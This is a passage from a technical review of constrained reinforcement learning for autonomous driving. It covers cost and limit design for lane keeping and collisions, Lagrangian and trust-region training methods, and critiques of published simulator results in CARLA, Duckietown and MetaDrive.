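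A **tolerated band** makes the cost start before the car reaches the line, without penalising ordinary wandering. With a band of 0.4 metres, the cost starts when the car is 0.4 metres from the lane centre and 0.4 metres short of touching the line, and it grows as the car drifts further. The car can still meet a limit on the average cost despite a long excursion if it stays centred for enough other steps. To keep the car inside its lane at all times, the designer must require $\lvert e_t\rvert\le0.8$ at every step, with an allowance for heading.

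The **off-road indicator** is the most permissive. Car A has a cost of 0 if its excursions are into the oncoming lane and 0.10 if they are over the verge. In *CaRL* (2025), the events that end an episode include leaving the drivable area and straying more than 30 metres from the route. The 30-metre threshold is meant to catch wrong turns at intersections and would not detect a car in the neighbouring lane.

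Published reward functions use distance from the lane centre far more often than line crossing. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists 38 papers with a term for deviation and five with a term for lane invasion. *UMBRELLA* (2021), for instance, uses the negative distance to the lane centre. Distance gives a signal at every step, but the crossing rate still needs to be measured separately. *CORAL* (2026) reports both for a policy tested in eight CARLA towns, with a mean deviation below 0.35 metres and a lane-invasion rate below 1.5% in every town. A mean of 0.35 metres alone would be compatible with the example car being on or over the line 44% of the time.

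None of these formulas prevents weaving. The 2019 CARLA study first rewarded only speed and closeness to the lane centre, and its trained cars oscillated around the centre because this earned almost as much reward as driving straight. Adding a term for heading error fixed this. A band cost allows even more weaving, since every position inside the band has zero cost, so it may need a separate limit on heading error or steering rate.

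A cost can also fail if it measures changes in lane overlap instead of the overlap itself. The original CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues write it out, subtracts twice the change in the share of the car that overlaps the other lane. Moving fully into that lane subtracts 2 points, as many as the car gains from 2 metres of progress. Staying there subtracts nothing more, and moving back restores the 2 points. Without discounting, a car could drive almost the whole road in the wrong lane and return just before the end with no net penalty.

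### Getting past the parked vehicle

Suppose the parked vehicle is also 1.9 metres wide and stands in the middle of the lane. If the example car moves 3 metres to the side, it leaves a gap of 1.1 metres. At 10 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² to start the shift and the same to stop it, moving out takes 2 seconds, or 20 metres of road. If the car then drives 20 metres at the full offset and takes another 20 to move back, its mean deviation over the 200-metre road is

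$$\frac{20\times1.5+20\times3+20\times1.5}{200}=0.6\text{ metres},$$

even if it is perfectly centred everywhere else. That is three times the 0.2-metre limit.

A policy can meet the limit in several ways that the designer probably did not want. It can stop behind the parked vehicle. Because the limit applies to an average over episodes, the policy can also pass in one episode out of three and stop in the other two. Or it can pass every time and then stop in the middle of its lane for 40 seconds, which brings the mean over time down to 0.2 metres. The limit also favours a sharp swerve over a gentle one. At a gentler sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², each shift takes about 35 metres instead of 20, and the mean deviation rises from 0.6 to 0.82 metres.

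Gao and colleagues use separate limits for collisions and lane deviation, but these do not make the manoeuvre possible. The designer would still have to raise the lane limit to 0.6 metres, which would let the car be on or over the line up to 75% of the time on an empty road.

Another option is to rank the objectives. If avoiding collisions comes first, lane keeping second and progress third, the car stays stopped behind the parked vehicle, because stopping satisfies the first two. If progress ranks above lane keeping, the car gets past, but it may leave its lane whenever doing so gains even a metre, for example to overtake a car that is only slightly slower. It would work better to set a required level of progress, such as reaching the end of the road within 30 seconds, and then choose the safe drive that meets it with the least lane deviation.

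Measuring the cost as distance from a moving reference path, which a planner draws around the parked vehicle, removes the conflict. The path has to shift gradually, since a jump from one lane centre to the next would add 3.5 metres of deviation in a single step. A car that follows the path perfectly has a cost of zero and can stay within 0.2 metres of it throughout. But the cost would also be zero if the path went into the oncoming lane for no reason and the car followed it, so something else has to check the path.

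Suspending the lane cost near an obstacle leaves it unchanged on the rest of the road. In the example, the program could switch it off from 30 metres before the parked vehicle to 30 metres after it, just enough for the manoeuvre above. No deviation within that window adds to the lane cost, even a swing off the far side of the road, so the off-road and collision costs must stay on. If any stationary vehicle within 30 metres triggers the suspension, a street with cars parked along the kerb has no lane limit. Suspension seems the best of the four answers for the parked vehicle, provided that the program applies it only when an obstacle blocks the lane and there is a clear space to move into.

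### How a vehicle regulation states the limit

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) also suspends lane keeping under set conditions. It governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods without driver input. It applies at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

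The system must keep the vehicle inside its lane and must not unintentionally cross any lane marking. The measurement runs from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. This is a state-wise constraint with a line-crossing indicator:

$$c_t=\mathbb{1}[\text{a front tyre crosses the marking and no permitted manoeuvre is under way}]\le0\quad\text{at every step}.$$

The lane-keeping rule does not use an average or allow a car to spend some fraction of its time outside the lane. Car A would break the rule the first time it left its lane, unless it was carrying out a permitted manoeuvre, and car B would comply.

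A vehicle with adequate sensors to the front, side and rear may cross a marking on purpose in four situations: to change lanes, to avoid an imminent collision, to open a corridor for emergency vehicles, and to drive round an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. When driving round an obstacle, the system may enter the next lane only if an ordinary lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre does not add to the risk. It must keep enough distance from other road users and aim to return completely to its own lane. It must also aim to keep the extra sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² or less, which rules out the sharp swerve that a limit on mean deviation favours.

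The example car's 3-metre shift would put its side 2.2 metres over the line. Once a vehicle crosses by more than 1 metre, the regulation requires the same check of the next lane as for a lane change. Unless more specific traffic rules apply, a vehicle approaching in that lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². The regulation doesn't cover the example road if it has oncoming traffic and no barrier, but a designer could still use these conditions in the simulator to add much of what a simple 30-metre window lacks.

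The word "unintentionally" is harder to express as a cost. If a policy outputs only steering and acceleration, the simulator cannot distinguish an intended lane change from a drift. Under the United Nations regulation, the lane change procedure begins when the indicators come on, and the lane-keeping function is then temporarily suspended. A designer could add an indicator to the policy's actions and suspend the cost while it is on, but a policy trained this way might learn to leave it on permanently. The regulation rules this out by requiring that an ordinary lane change have a reason and be completed without undue delay, and the simulator would need equivalent rules.

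### Weights and recorded driving in place of a limit

The alternative to writing such conditions is to penalise lane deviation in the reward and let training determine when deviating is worthwhile. Suppose the example car earns 1 point per metre travelled and loses $w$ points per metre of deviation at each step, with ten steps per second. The manoeuvre above adds up to 120 metre-steps of deviation and gains the 100 metres beyond the parked vehicle. Without discounting, passing therefore scores higher than stopping as long as $w$ is below 0.83, and no special rule for parked vehicles is necessary. But, as with a fixed crash penalty, $w$ does not set a limit on deviation that anyone could check.

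*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this. The safety part of its reward has a weight of 0.4 and penalises lateral deviation, closeness to other road users and broken traffic rules. Progress has a weight of 0.3, and comfort and certainty about the scene have 0.15 each. When the team raised the weight on progress to 0.5, route completion rose by 2.1% and collisions rose by 0.002 per kilometre, about a third of the 0.006 per kilometre that the full system had in a related comparison.

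The same work tests whether a continuous signal helps, a comparison that was missing for the collision costs. With a reward based only on events such as crashes and lane departures, the average lateral deviation was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the full reward (the slides do not give the unit). The collision rate was 0.009 per kilometre, compared with 0.006. Both results favour the continuous reward, but the difference in collisions is nine crashes versus six over 1,000 kilometres, and the slides do not report the spread across training runs. All the driving took place in the CARLA simulator.

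Besides using weights, Uddin and colleagues constrain the car to a corridor around its route, which narrows when the scene is "fragile", and add penalties through a Lagrangian objective. If a parked vehicle made the scene count as fragile, the corridor would be narrowest where the car has to leave its lane. In the running example, the corridor would need to widen there once the next lane was clear.

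A designer can also try to learn the limit from people. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, used inD, a set of vehicle paths that drones recorded at urban intersections. They assume that the probability of a movement from state $s$ to the next state $s'$ falls with a learned function $\phi$, unrelated to the safety index above:

$$p(s'\mid s)\propto\exp\left(-\phi(s,s')\right),\qquad\phi(s,s')\ge0.$$

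$\phi$ should be low for movements that human drivers often make and high for unusual ones. The planner must keep $\phi$ at or below 0.05 at every step, alongside hand-set limits on speed, acceleration and distance to the vehicle in front. In principle this suits the parked vehicle well, because people drive round parked vehicles, so a large deviation could get a low $\phi$ next to one and a high $\phi$ on an empty road. This requires that the recordings contain such manoeuvres and that the inputs to $\phi$ describe the obstacle.

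The printed training objective is flawed, however, because Geng and colleagues treat the normalising term, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, as a constant when it depends on $\phi$. Taken literally, the best solution is then $\phi=0$ everywhere, which would make every movement acceptable. Their code may handle this correctly, but their main result does not show whether it does. They report that the planner broke the learned constraint in 0.0% of cases, including on recordings from roundabouts and motorways that it had not trained on. On a second inD recording, all four methods they compared broke it at most 0.08% of the time. The lowest rate, 0.00%, came from a search method that broke a hand-set limit on speed or motion 32% of the time. Since such different driving almost never broke the learned constraint, the constraint may not exclude much.

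The planner also broke the "collision" constraint in 4.7% of cases on the roundabout recording and 4.6% on the motorway recording. The paper defines this as coming within 10 metres of the vehicle in front, so these are not necessarily crashes.

Even a well-trained version would learn common driving habits, including bad ones. If most drivers in the recordings cut a corner across the line, it would treat doing so as acceptable. The threshold of 0.05 also has no physical unit. An inspector can measure whether a tyre crossed a marking, but would need the trained network and the same inputs to check that $\phi$ stayed below 0.05. A pass would show only that the network classified the driving as ordinary.

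## Training a policy to stay within the limits

Once a designer has written the costs and limits, training has to find a policy that keeps to them. The older approach was to put a fixed collision penalty in the reward, train a policy, count its crashes and try again with a different penalty. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* for a simulated car turning left at an intersection without signals, where it might meet another car and a pedestrian. The policy chose between hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration. It earned 1 point for completing the turn. The team varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 points and the penalty per step up to 0.05 points. A larger collision penalty made the car more cautious, while a larger penalty per step made it faster and riskier, so choosing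 the penalties meant trading safety against crossing time.

Little of that range was usable. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed in an acceptable time, and at a penalty of 5 the car never left its starting position. The team wanted a collision probability below 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). In 10,000 simulated runs with both road users, the policy trained with the penalty alone collided in 0.96% of runs, compared with 3.62% for a hand-written set of driving rules. This was still almost a hundred times the target. When a separate check removed risky actions before the policy could choose them, there were no collisions in the same test.

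Standing still was probably not the best policy even at a penalty of 5. Ignoring discounting and the cost per step, a car that crashes with probability $p$ scores $(1-p)-5p$ on average, which is better than standing still whenever $p$ is below one in six. Trained policies crashed far less often than that. The car more likely stood still because of the early stall that Knox and colleagues warn of, since a policy early in training crashes in more than one in six attempts. At a penalty of 1.5, crossing is better than standing still as long as the car crashes in fewer than 40% of attempts, so the policy is much less likely to stall before it learns to cross safely.

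### Letting training set the penalty

To adjust the penalty automatically, constrained training usually combines the reward, the cost and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian. For a single cost it is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right),\qquad\lambda\ge0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an opponent could choose $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. Against a policy that exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent could push $L$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. Against a policy within the limit, the opponent's best choice gives $L=J_R$: either $\lambda=0$ or, exactly at the limit, any value at all. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit, which is the solution of the CMDP.

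Training approximates this contest by alternating two steps. In the policy step, $\lambda$ stays fixed. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, so the policy only has to maximise $J_R-\lambda J_C$, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do that with the modified reward $r-\lambda c$. In the multiplier step, the policy stays fixed. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C-d)$, and moving against it to lower $L$ gives

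$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate that sets the size of the step. *Uzawa’s method*, a set of notes on optimisation, describes the same step, a gradient move on the multiplier that replaces any negative result with zero. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and its own update.

Take the example car with a limit of 0.02 crashes per episode, a multiplier of 100 and a learning rate of 500. In a batch of 200 episodes it hits the parked vehicle 20 times, so $J_C=0.10$ and the new multiplier is

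$$100+500\times(0.10-0.02)=140.$$

In the next policy step, each crash subtracts 140 points instead of 100, so the car has to drive 40 metres more to make up for it. If the crash rate later falls to 0.01, the multiplier changes by $500\times(0.01-0.02)=-5$, which slightly reduces the penalty. The multiplier can rise much faster than it falls, because one update adds 490 if the policy crashes in every episode but subtracts only 10 if it never crashes.

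### Lane keeping on a model road

Gao and colleagues applied this method to Duckietown, a platform of model roads and small robots that steer by camera. The reward was the forward distance travelled at each step. One cost was the lateral deviation, averaged over the episode, with a limit of 5 centimetres. The other cost was 1 for a collision with an obstacle or boundary, summed over the episode, with a limit of 0.02. They updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. They trained one version that chose from a short list of actions and one with continuous control, and compared each with plain PPO under a fixed reward. The results come from 100 simulated test episodes on a small loop, averaged over two training runs.

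| Policy | Mean lane deviation in decimetres (limit 0.5) | Collision cost (limit 0.02) | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, discrete actions | 0.66 | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Plain PPO, discrete actions | 0.99 | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Constrained, continuous actions | 0.31 | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Plain PPO, continuous actions | 1.04 | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The constrained policies beat plain PPO in every column, although the continuous version's distance varied by 22 points between runs, twice its lead over PPO. They met only one of their four limits, the continuous version's lane limit. The discrete version's collision cost was more than eight times its limit. The continuous version's was 0.05, two and a half times its limit, and even that is unlikely to be due to chance. If an episode can contain at most one collision, a policy exactly at the limit would have five or more in 100 episodes only about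 5% of the time, and the 0.05 is an average over two runs, which makes chance even less likely.

The limit affected the driving even where the policy failed to meet it. When the team loosened the lane limit from 0.5 to 0.75 decimetres, the discrete policy turned less often, strayed further from the centre and covered more distance. Gao and colleagues present this as an advantage over tuning weights by hand for each road. However, the published comparison uses only one fixed reward for plain PPO, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed weight would have done as well.

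The multiplier update in the paper appears to have the wrong sign. For each cost, with limit $\alpha$, it reads

$$\lambda^{\text{new}}=\max\left(0,\ \lambda^{\text{old}}-\eta\,(J_C-\alpha)\right),$$

whereas the paper's own objective, which has the same form as the Lagrangian above, requires a plus. With the minus sign, the penalty would shrink to zero while the car exceeded its limit and grow without end while the car stayed below it. The constrained policies had much lower costs than plain PPO, so this is more likely a misprint than an error in the program. There is also a small mismatch between the two steps: the multiplier responds to undiscounted costs, while the policy step works with discounted ones.

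After training, Gao and colleagues tested the policy on a real Duckiebot, the platform's small wheeled robot, using a small loop, a zigzag course and a loop with obstacles. They report that it drove smoothly despite differences in lighting and obstacles. For the results, they refer readers to a demonstration video, and they give no lane deviation or collision cost for any of the three courses. The paper therefore shows that the policy could drive the robot, but not whether it stayed within the limits.

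### Why the multiplier oscillates

In Lagrangian training, costs often swing above and below the limit. The multiplier grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost has come back down to the limit. The policy then keeps getting more cautious for a while, and the cost drops well below the limit. As a result, the multiplier slowly falls and crashes increase again.

A simplified model shows the cycle. Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier at which the cost would stay at the limit, and suppose that training lowers the cost at a rate proportional to how far $\lambda$ is above it:

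$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(J_C-d),\qquad\frac{dJ_C}{dt}=-k\,(\lambda-\lambda^*).$$

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

$$\frac{d^2J_C}{dt^2}=-\eta k\,(J_C-d),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The cost swings around $d$ forever, with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{\eta k}$. A lower learning rate makes the swings slower but doesn't damp them. What does damp them is adding $K(J_C-d)$ to the penalty, with a positive constant $K$, so that it responds to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. The cost equation then gains the term $-kK\,dJ_C/dt$, which acts as friction.

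The lag would also disappear if the policy finished adapting to each multiplier value before the multiplier changed again. Gao and colleagues instead updated both at once, because training on two timescales takes too much computation in a detailed physical simulator.

Some oscillation remains even with a perfect policy step, because the best policy can change abruptly as the penalty changes. Suppose the example car has only two ways to drive. It can always pass the parked vehicle, crashing in 10% of episodes and averaging 190 points, or always stop behind it and collect 100. With the penalty, passing scores $190-0.1\lambda$, which is better than stopping only when $\lambda$ is below 900. With a limit of 0.02, the best solution is to pass in one episode out of five, but for any multiplier other than 900, the policy step chooses either always passing or always stopping. The multiplier hovers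 around 900 while the policy switches between the two. The saved policy may then have a crash rate of 10% or zero, depending on when training stops. Real policies have options in between, such as passing slowly, which make the change less abrupt.

One way to prevent the cycle is never to lower the multiplier. Leng and colleagues use the penalty

$$\lambda\,\max\left\{0,\ Q_c(s,a)-d\right\},$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is a network's estimate of the future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d$ is 0.05. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is never negative, so the multiplier rises whenever a sampled state exceeds the limit and otherwise stays where it is. States below the limit no longer offset states above it, which makes this stricter than a limit on the average. The danger is that crashes early in training leave a permanently high penalty and a timid car. Leng and colleagues' full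 method showed little sign of this in their simulated intersections, where the car failed to arrive within 25 seconds without having crashed in only 0.5% of episodes. That method also corrected risky actions as the car drove, so the result does not isolate the effect of the multiplier.

### Checking the limit at each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that applies the limit to every policy update instead of carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. It relies on the *advantage*, which is how much more reward or cost an action brings than the policy's average in the same state. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the new policy that solves

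$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A_R(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]\le d,\qquad\bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The averages are over states visited by the old policy and actions chosen by the new one. $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the old policy's reward and cost advantages. The last condition caps the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies choose their actions. This cap keeps the new policy in a "trust region" around the old one, where data from the old policy are still informative.

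An update has four stages:

1. Drive with the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the advantages. Since all the data come from the old policy, each action gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.
3. Solve a simplified version of the problem. *TRC* (2023) describes the usual simplification, which treats the reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and the divergence as quadratic.
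4. Test the proposed step on the recorded data, and shorten it until the estimated cost and the divergence are acceptable.

Suppose the car's discounted crash cost is 0.015, the limit is 0.02 and $\gamma=0.99$. That leaves 0.005, so the mean cost advantage of the new policy may be at most $0.005\times0.01=0.00005$. If the cost is already 0.03, the mean advantage has to be $-0.0001$ or lower, so the new policy must be safer than the old one. When no policy inside the trust region is safe enough, CPO takes a step that lowers the cost, regardless of the reward.

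CPO comes with a guarantee for each update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises it as a bound on the worst constraint violation and the worst loss of performance. If the old policy meets the limit and the program solves the update exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest size that the new policy's mean cost advantage reaches in any state. The bound is very loose for driving. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the fraction is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Even an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.001 adds 1.4 to the limit, and a crash that ends the episode can never cost more than 1, so the bound excludes nothing. CPO's inventors also derived an update with a stronger guarantee, but its steps were too small in practice when the discount factor is close to 1. *Safe Continual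 Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) points out that implementations only approximate even the trust-region version. A policy trained with CPO can therefore exceed its limit, and someone has to measure whether it does.

*CRPO* (2020) uses a simpler rule, with no multiplier and no constrained subproblem. After each batch, the program compares every estimated cost with its limit plus a small tolerance. If no cost is over, it takes an ordinary step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it picks one cost that is over and takes a step to lower it, ignoring the reward. With a limit of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.005, if the example car had a 10% crash rate, the program would take only cost-lowering steps until the car crashed in at most 2.5% of episodes.

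The rule uses only the latest batch, so old violations don't accumulate as they do in a multiplier. The policy still moves back and forth across the limit, and when two costs conflict, as with the cyclist and the tailgating vehicle in Lian and colleagues' example, lowering one can push the other over its limit. The guarantee applies to long training. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, so halving them takes four times as many updates. The guarantee covers a policy picked at random from those at the reward steps, so the last policy may exceed the limit.

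### Limits for every start and for the worst episodes

All the methods so far, apart from Leng and colleagues' penalty, can satisfy the limit by offsetting hard situations with easy ones. If the example car never crashes in the 90% of episodes that start far from the parked vehicle, but crashes in a fifth of the 10% that start close behind it, its average crash rate is 0.02. This meets a limit of 0.02, even though the crash rate from the close start is 0.2.

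Ma and Guan (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, apply the limit to each starting state separately. They replace the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[V_R(s)-\lambda(s)\left(V_C(s)-d\right)\right],$$

where $V_R(s)$ and $V_C(s)$ are the expected reward and cost returns when the car starts in $s$. The penalty can then be high behind the parked vehicle and zero on the open road.

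Ma and Guan call a state infeasible if no policy can meet the limit from there. For example, a car three metres behind the parked vehicle at 10 m/s will hit it whatever the driver does. The multiplier keeps rising in such states because nothing can bring the cost within the limit, so a very large value marks the state as infeasible, and the policy learns the least dangerous action available. In feasible states, the policy is meant to keep the *expected* cost within the limit. This is weaker than the state-wise constraint defined earlier, which applies at every time step. With a limit of 0.02, the car may still crash in 2% of the episodes that begin in any given feasible state.

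Ma and Guan claim theoretical guarantees that their method has no more cost and no less reward than methods that limit the average. The claim about cost is plausible, because if every start meets the limit, the average does too. The claim about reward is harder to accept. When every start is feasible, any policy that Ma and Guan allow is also allowed under a limit on the average, so the best policy under the average limit must earn at least as much reward. If their claim is about exact solutions, it could then hold only if the two rewards were equal.

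Exact Penalty Optimization, one of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' software package, replaces the state-dependent multipliers with one fixed penalty coefficient, which the designer again has to choose. The method works if this coefficient exceeds the largest multiplier needed in any feasible state.

**Tail constraints** limit the worst episodes instead of the average one. The standard measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean cost over the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes:

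$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_{1-\beta}^{1}F_C^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau\le d.$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of an episode, and $F_C^{-1}(\tau)$ is the cost that a fraction $\tau$ of episodes do not exceed. *TRC* combines this kind of constraint with the trust-region approach of CPO.

The tail of the cost distribution matters when costs vary in size. Suppose one policy has a mean lane deviation of 0.2 metres in every episode, while another has 0.1 metres in nine episodes out of ten and 1.1 metres in the tenth. Both average 0.2 metres overall. In the worst tenth of episodes, the first averages 0.2 metres and the second 1.1, so a limit of 0.3 metres on the average over those episodes allows only the first policy.

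If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, limiting the CVaR is equivalent to setting a lower limit on the average cost. When the fraction $p$ of episodes that end in a crash is no larger than $\beta$, the CVaR is $p/\beta$, so limiting the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 0.2 is the same as limiting the average over all episodes to 0.02. The designer could set the lower limit directly and avoid relying on only the worst tenth of each batch for the estimate.

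Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, train a policy to drive a car across simulated intersections. Several networks predict the distribution of future reward, and the policy maximises the mean of the lowest part of that distribution. This makes the car averse to rare disasters but sets no limit on the collision rate. As with a fixed penalty, the result depends on how many points a crash subtracts. The team adds a safety filter because the learned policy alone has no formal guarantee.

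### Adding a short-term constraint

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a limit on the total cost restrains the car only once training has converged. Their method, LSTC, keeps such a limit as its long-term constraint, with a cost of 1 for a collision or lane departure. It adds a short-term constraint, which requires every stretch of five time steps to contain only "feasible" states, meaning those that satisfy rules on speed, time to collision, heading error and similar quantities.

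A validation network takes a five-step stretch $\tau$ as input and outputs a number $B(\tau)$, which should be zero or less if all the states are feasible and positive otherwise. The policy step is again PPO, but it scores each action by

$$A_R-\lambda_l A_C-\lambda_s B(\tau),$$

where $\lambda_l$ and $\lambda_s$ are the long-term and short-term multipliers, starting at 0.1 and 0.5. An action can therefore lose points because it brings the car too close to another vehicle, even if no crash follows. At ten steps per second, five steps cover half a second. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs more than a second to stop, so most of the early warning has to come from the time-to-collision rule.

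The short-term constraint is still a penalty, so the policy can enter infeasible states during training and learns to avoid them as $\lambda_s$ rises. "Safe exploration" here therefore reduces visits to dangerous states but doesn't eliminate them. The validation network's training loss, as printed, penalises only positive outputs on feasible stretches and negative outputs on infeasible ones, so a network that outputs zero everywhere has zero loss. Such a network would classify every stretch as satisfying the constraint. Requiring outputs of at least 1 on infeasible stretches, for example, would rule this out.

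The paper also gives two versions of the multiplier update, with opposite signs. The equation in the text correctly raises the multipliers when the car breaks a constraint, but the pseudocode has the sign reversed. The pseudocode also runs the update only after a violation, so even with the sign corrected, the multipliers can only rise, as in Leng and colleagues' method.

Hu and colleagues tested LSTC in MetaDrive on 20 road maps that it had not trained on. The policy reached the destination in 91% of episodes with a mean cost of 1.31 per episode, compared with 63% and 2.56 for PPO with a single Lagrange multiplier. Hu and colleagues don't state the value of their long-term limit, so we can't tell whether the policy met it. The car still had more than one costly event per episode on average, which is far from their aim of keeping it in feasible states throughout.

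### A limit of zero

The natural limit for collisions is zero, which is also the hardest limit to train for. With $d=0$ and costs that are never negative, the Lagrangian update becomes $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta J_C$, so the multiplier rises with every crash and never falls. If training continues long enough with even occasional crashes, the penalty outweighs any reward for progress, and standing still becomes the best policy.

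When the limit is zero, the multiplier may have no correct value. Suppose that accepting a crash probability of $p$ lets the example car earn $150+100\sqrt{p}$ points, because the first small risks save the most time. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the best choice is $p=(50/\lambda)^2$. A multiplier of 1,000 gives a crash rate of 0.25%, and 10,000 gives 0.0025%, but no finite multiplier gives zero. The standard proofs that a suitable multiplier exists assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. They don't cover a limit of zero when costs can't be negative, because no policy can then meet that assumption.

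Exploration also makes a cost limit of zero hard to meet. A policy that picks its actions partly at random has some chance of steering into a parked vehicle, so its expected cost can't be exactly zero while it's still learning near obstacles. Methods that rely on a learned cost estimate have a similar problem, because the estimate is rarely exactly zero even where the car is safe, and each small positive error counts as a violation under a zero limit.

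Designers therefore tend to use small positive limits, such as 0.02 (Gao and colleagues) or 0.05 (Leng and colleagues). A very small limit behaves much like a limit of zero. With a limit of 0.001 and batches of 100 episodes, one crash raises the multiplier by $0.009\eta$, while a batch without crashes lowers it by only $0.001\eta$, so it takes nine clean batches to offset one crash. Li, Yu and colleagues add that in busy traffic the safety signal can become sparse or uninformative close to the limit.

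## How well the limits are kept inside the simulator

A limit can fail in three ways before a policy runs on a real vehicle. Training may end with the cost still above the limit, as it did for three of the four limits in Gao and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment. A policy may meet the limit on the roads it trained on and exceed it on others. Or the average cost may stay below the limit while a few episodes far exceed it.

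### The MetaDrive safety task

MetaDrive builds each road by joining randomly chosen blocks, such as straights, curves, roundabouts and intersections, and discards any block that would cross an existing one. Simulated traffic follows rules for keeping distance and changing lanes, and reacts to the learning car. In the safety task, the road also contains broken-down vehicles, cones and crash barriers. The policy receives 240 simulated laser distance readings with a range of 50 metres, the car's speed and heading, and checkpoints along its route.

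Li and colleagues add a cost of 1 at every time step in which the car touches a vehicle, an obstacle, the pavement or a building. A crash does not end the episode. The cost does not include distance from the lane centre, so results on this task concern collisions and road exits, not lane keeping.

The limits vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues allowed a cost of 1 per episode. Zhang and colleagues (2022), who doubled the traffic density, set a discounted limit of 0.1 for four of their methods and a limit of 0.02 for a fifth, Safety Layer, which corrects each action before the car carries it out. A more recent study, described below, allowed 25 per episode. At a cost of 1 per step and ten steps per second, a car could scrape along a barrier for 2.5 seconds in every episode and still meet that limit.

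Li and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and its cost stayed within their limit of 1 during training while its driving improved. The same algorithm with a fixed penalty learned faster, but its cost peaked during training.

### Policies that miss the limit

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained policies on three versions of the task with a limit of 25. The Easy, Medium and Hard versions have roads of 3, 5 and 7 blocks and traffic densities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. The baseline is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The other method adds CLIP, a ready-made model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP compares a view of the road from above with sentences such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle", and the method uses the scores in the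 reward and the multiplier update.

| Setting and method | Mean cost at end of training (limit 25) | Mean cost in test (limit 25) | Test episodes above 25 | Test episodes above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, baseline | 30.2 | 81.0 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Easy, with CLIP | 52.2 | 194.7 | 38.7% | 32.7% |
| Medium, baseline | 39.7 | 176.4 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Medium, with CLIP | 33.0 | 129.9 | 36.0% | 28.0% |
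| Hard, baseline | 40.9 | 149.8 | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| Hard, with CLIP | 43.8 | 105.1 | 26.0% | 19.4% |

Every mean cost in the table is above the limit. Only one of the 36 policies averaged there had a mean test cost of 25 or less.

The test costs are also several times the training costs. During training, the policy picks its actions partly at random and the traffic changes every episode. In the test, the policy always takes its average action and the traffic is fixed. The multiplier responds only to the training cost, so a policy could meet its limit in training and still exceed it in the form someone would deploy. One possible reason for the higher test cost is that a car without random variation keeps pushing against whatever it has hit. Consistent with this, the Hard baseline's episodes above 100, which Tetteh and Fleming call catastrophes, must average at least 400 for its overall average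 to be 149.8.

On Hard, CLIP reduced the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points, but on Easy the rate more than doubled. Earlier warning of collisions probably doesn't explain the improvement on Hard. Recalculating the multiplier without the CLIP term changed it by less than 0.0004 in every run, and in a separate racing task, none of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision. The main remaining difference is a reward bonus of roughly 0.06 points per step, which a stationary car can also receive.

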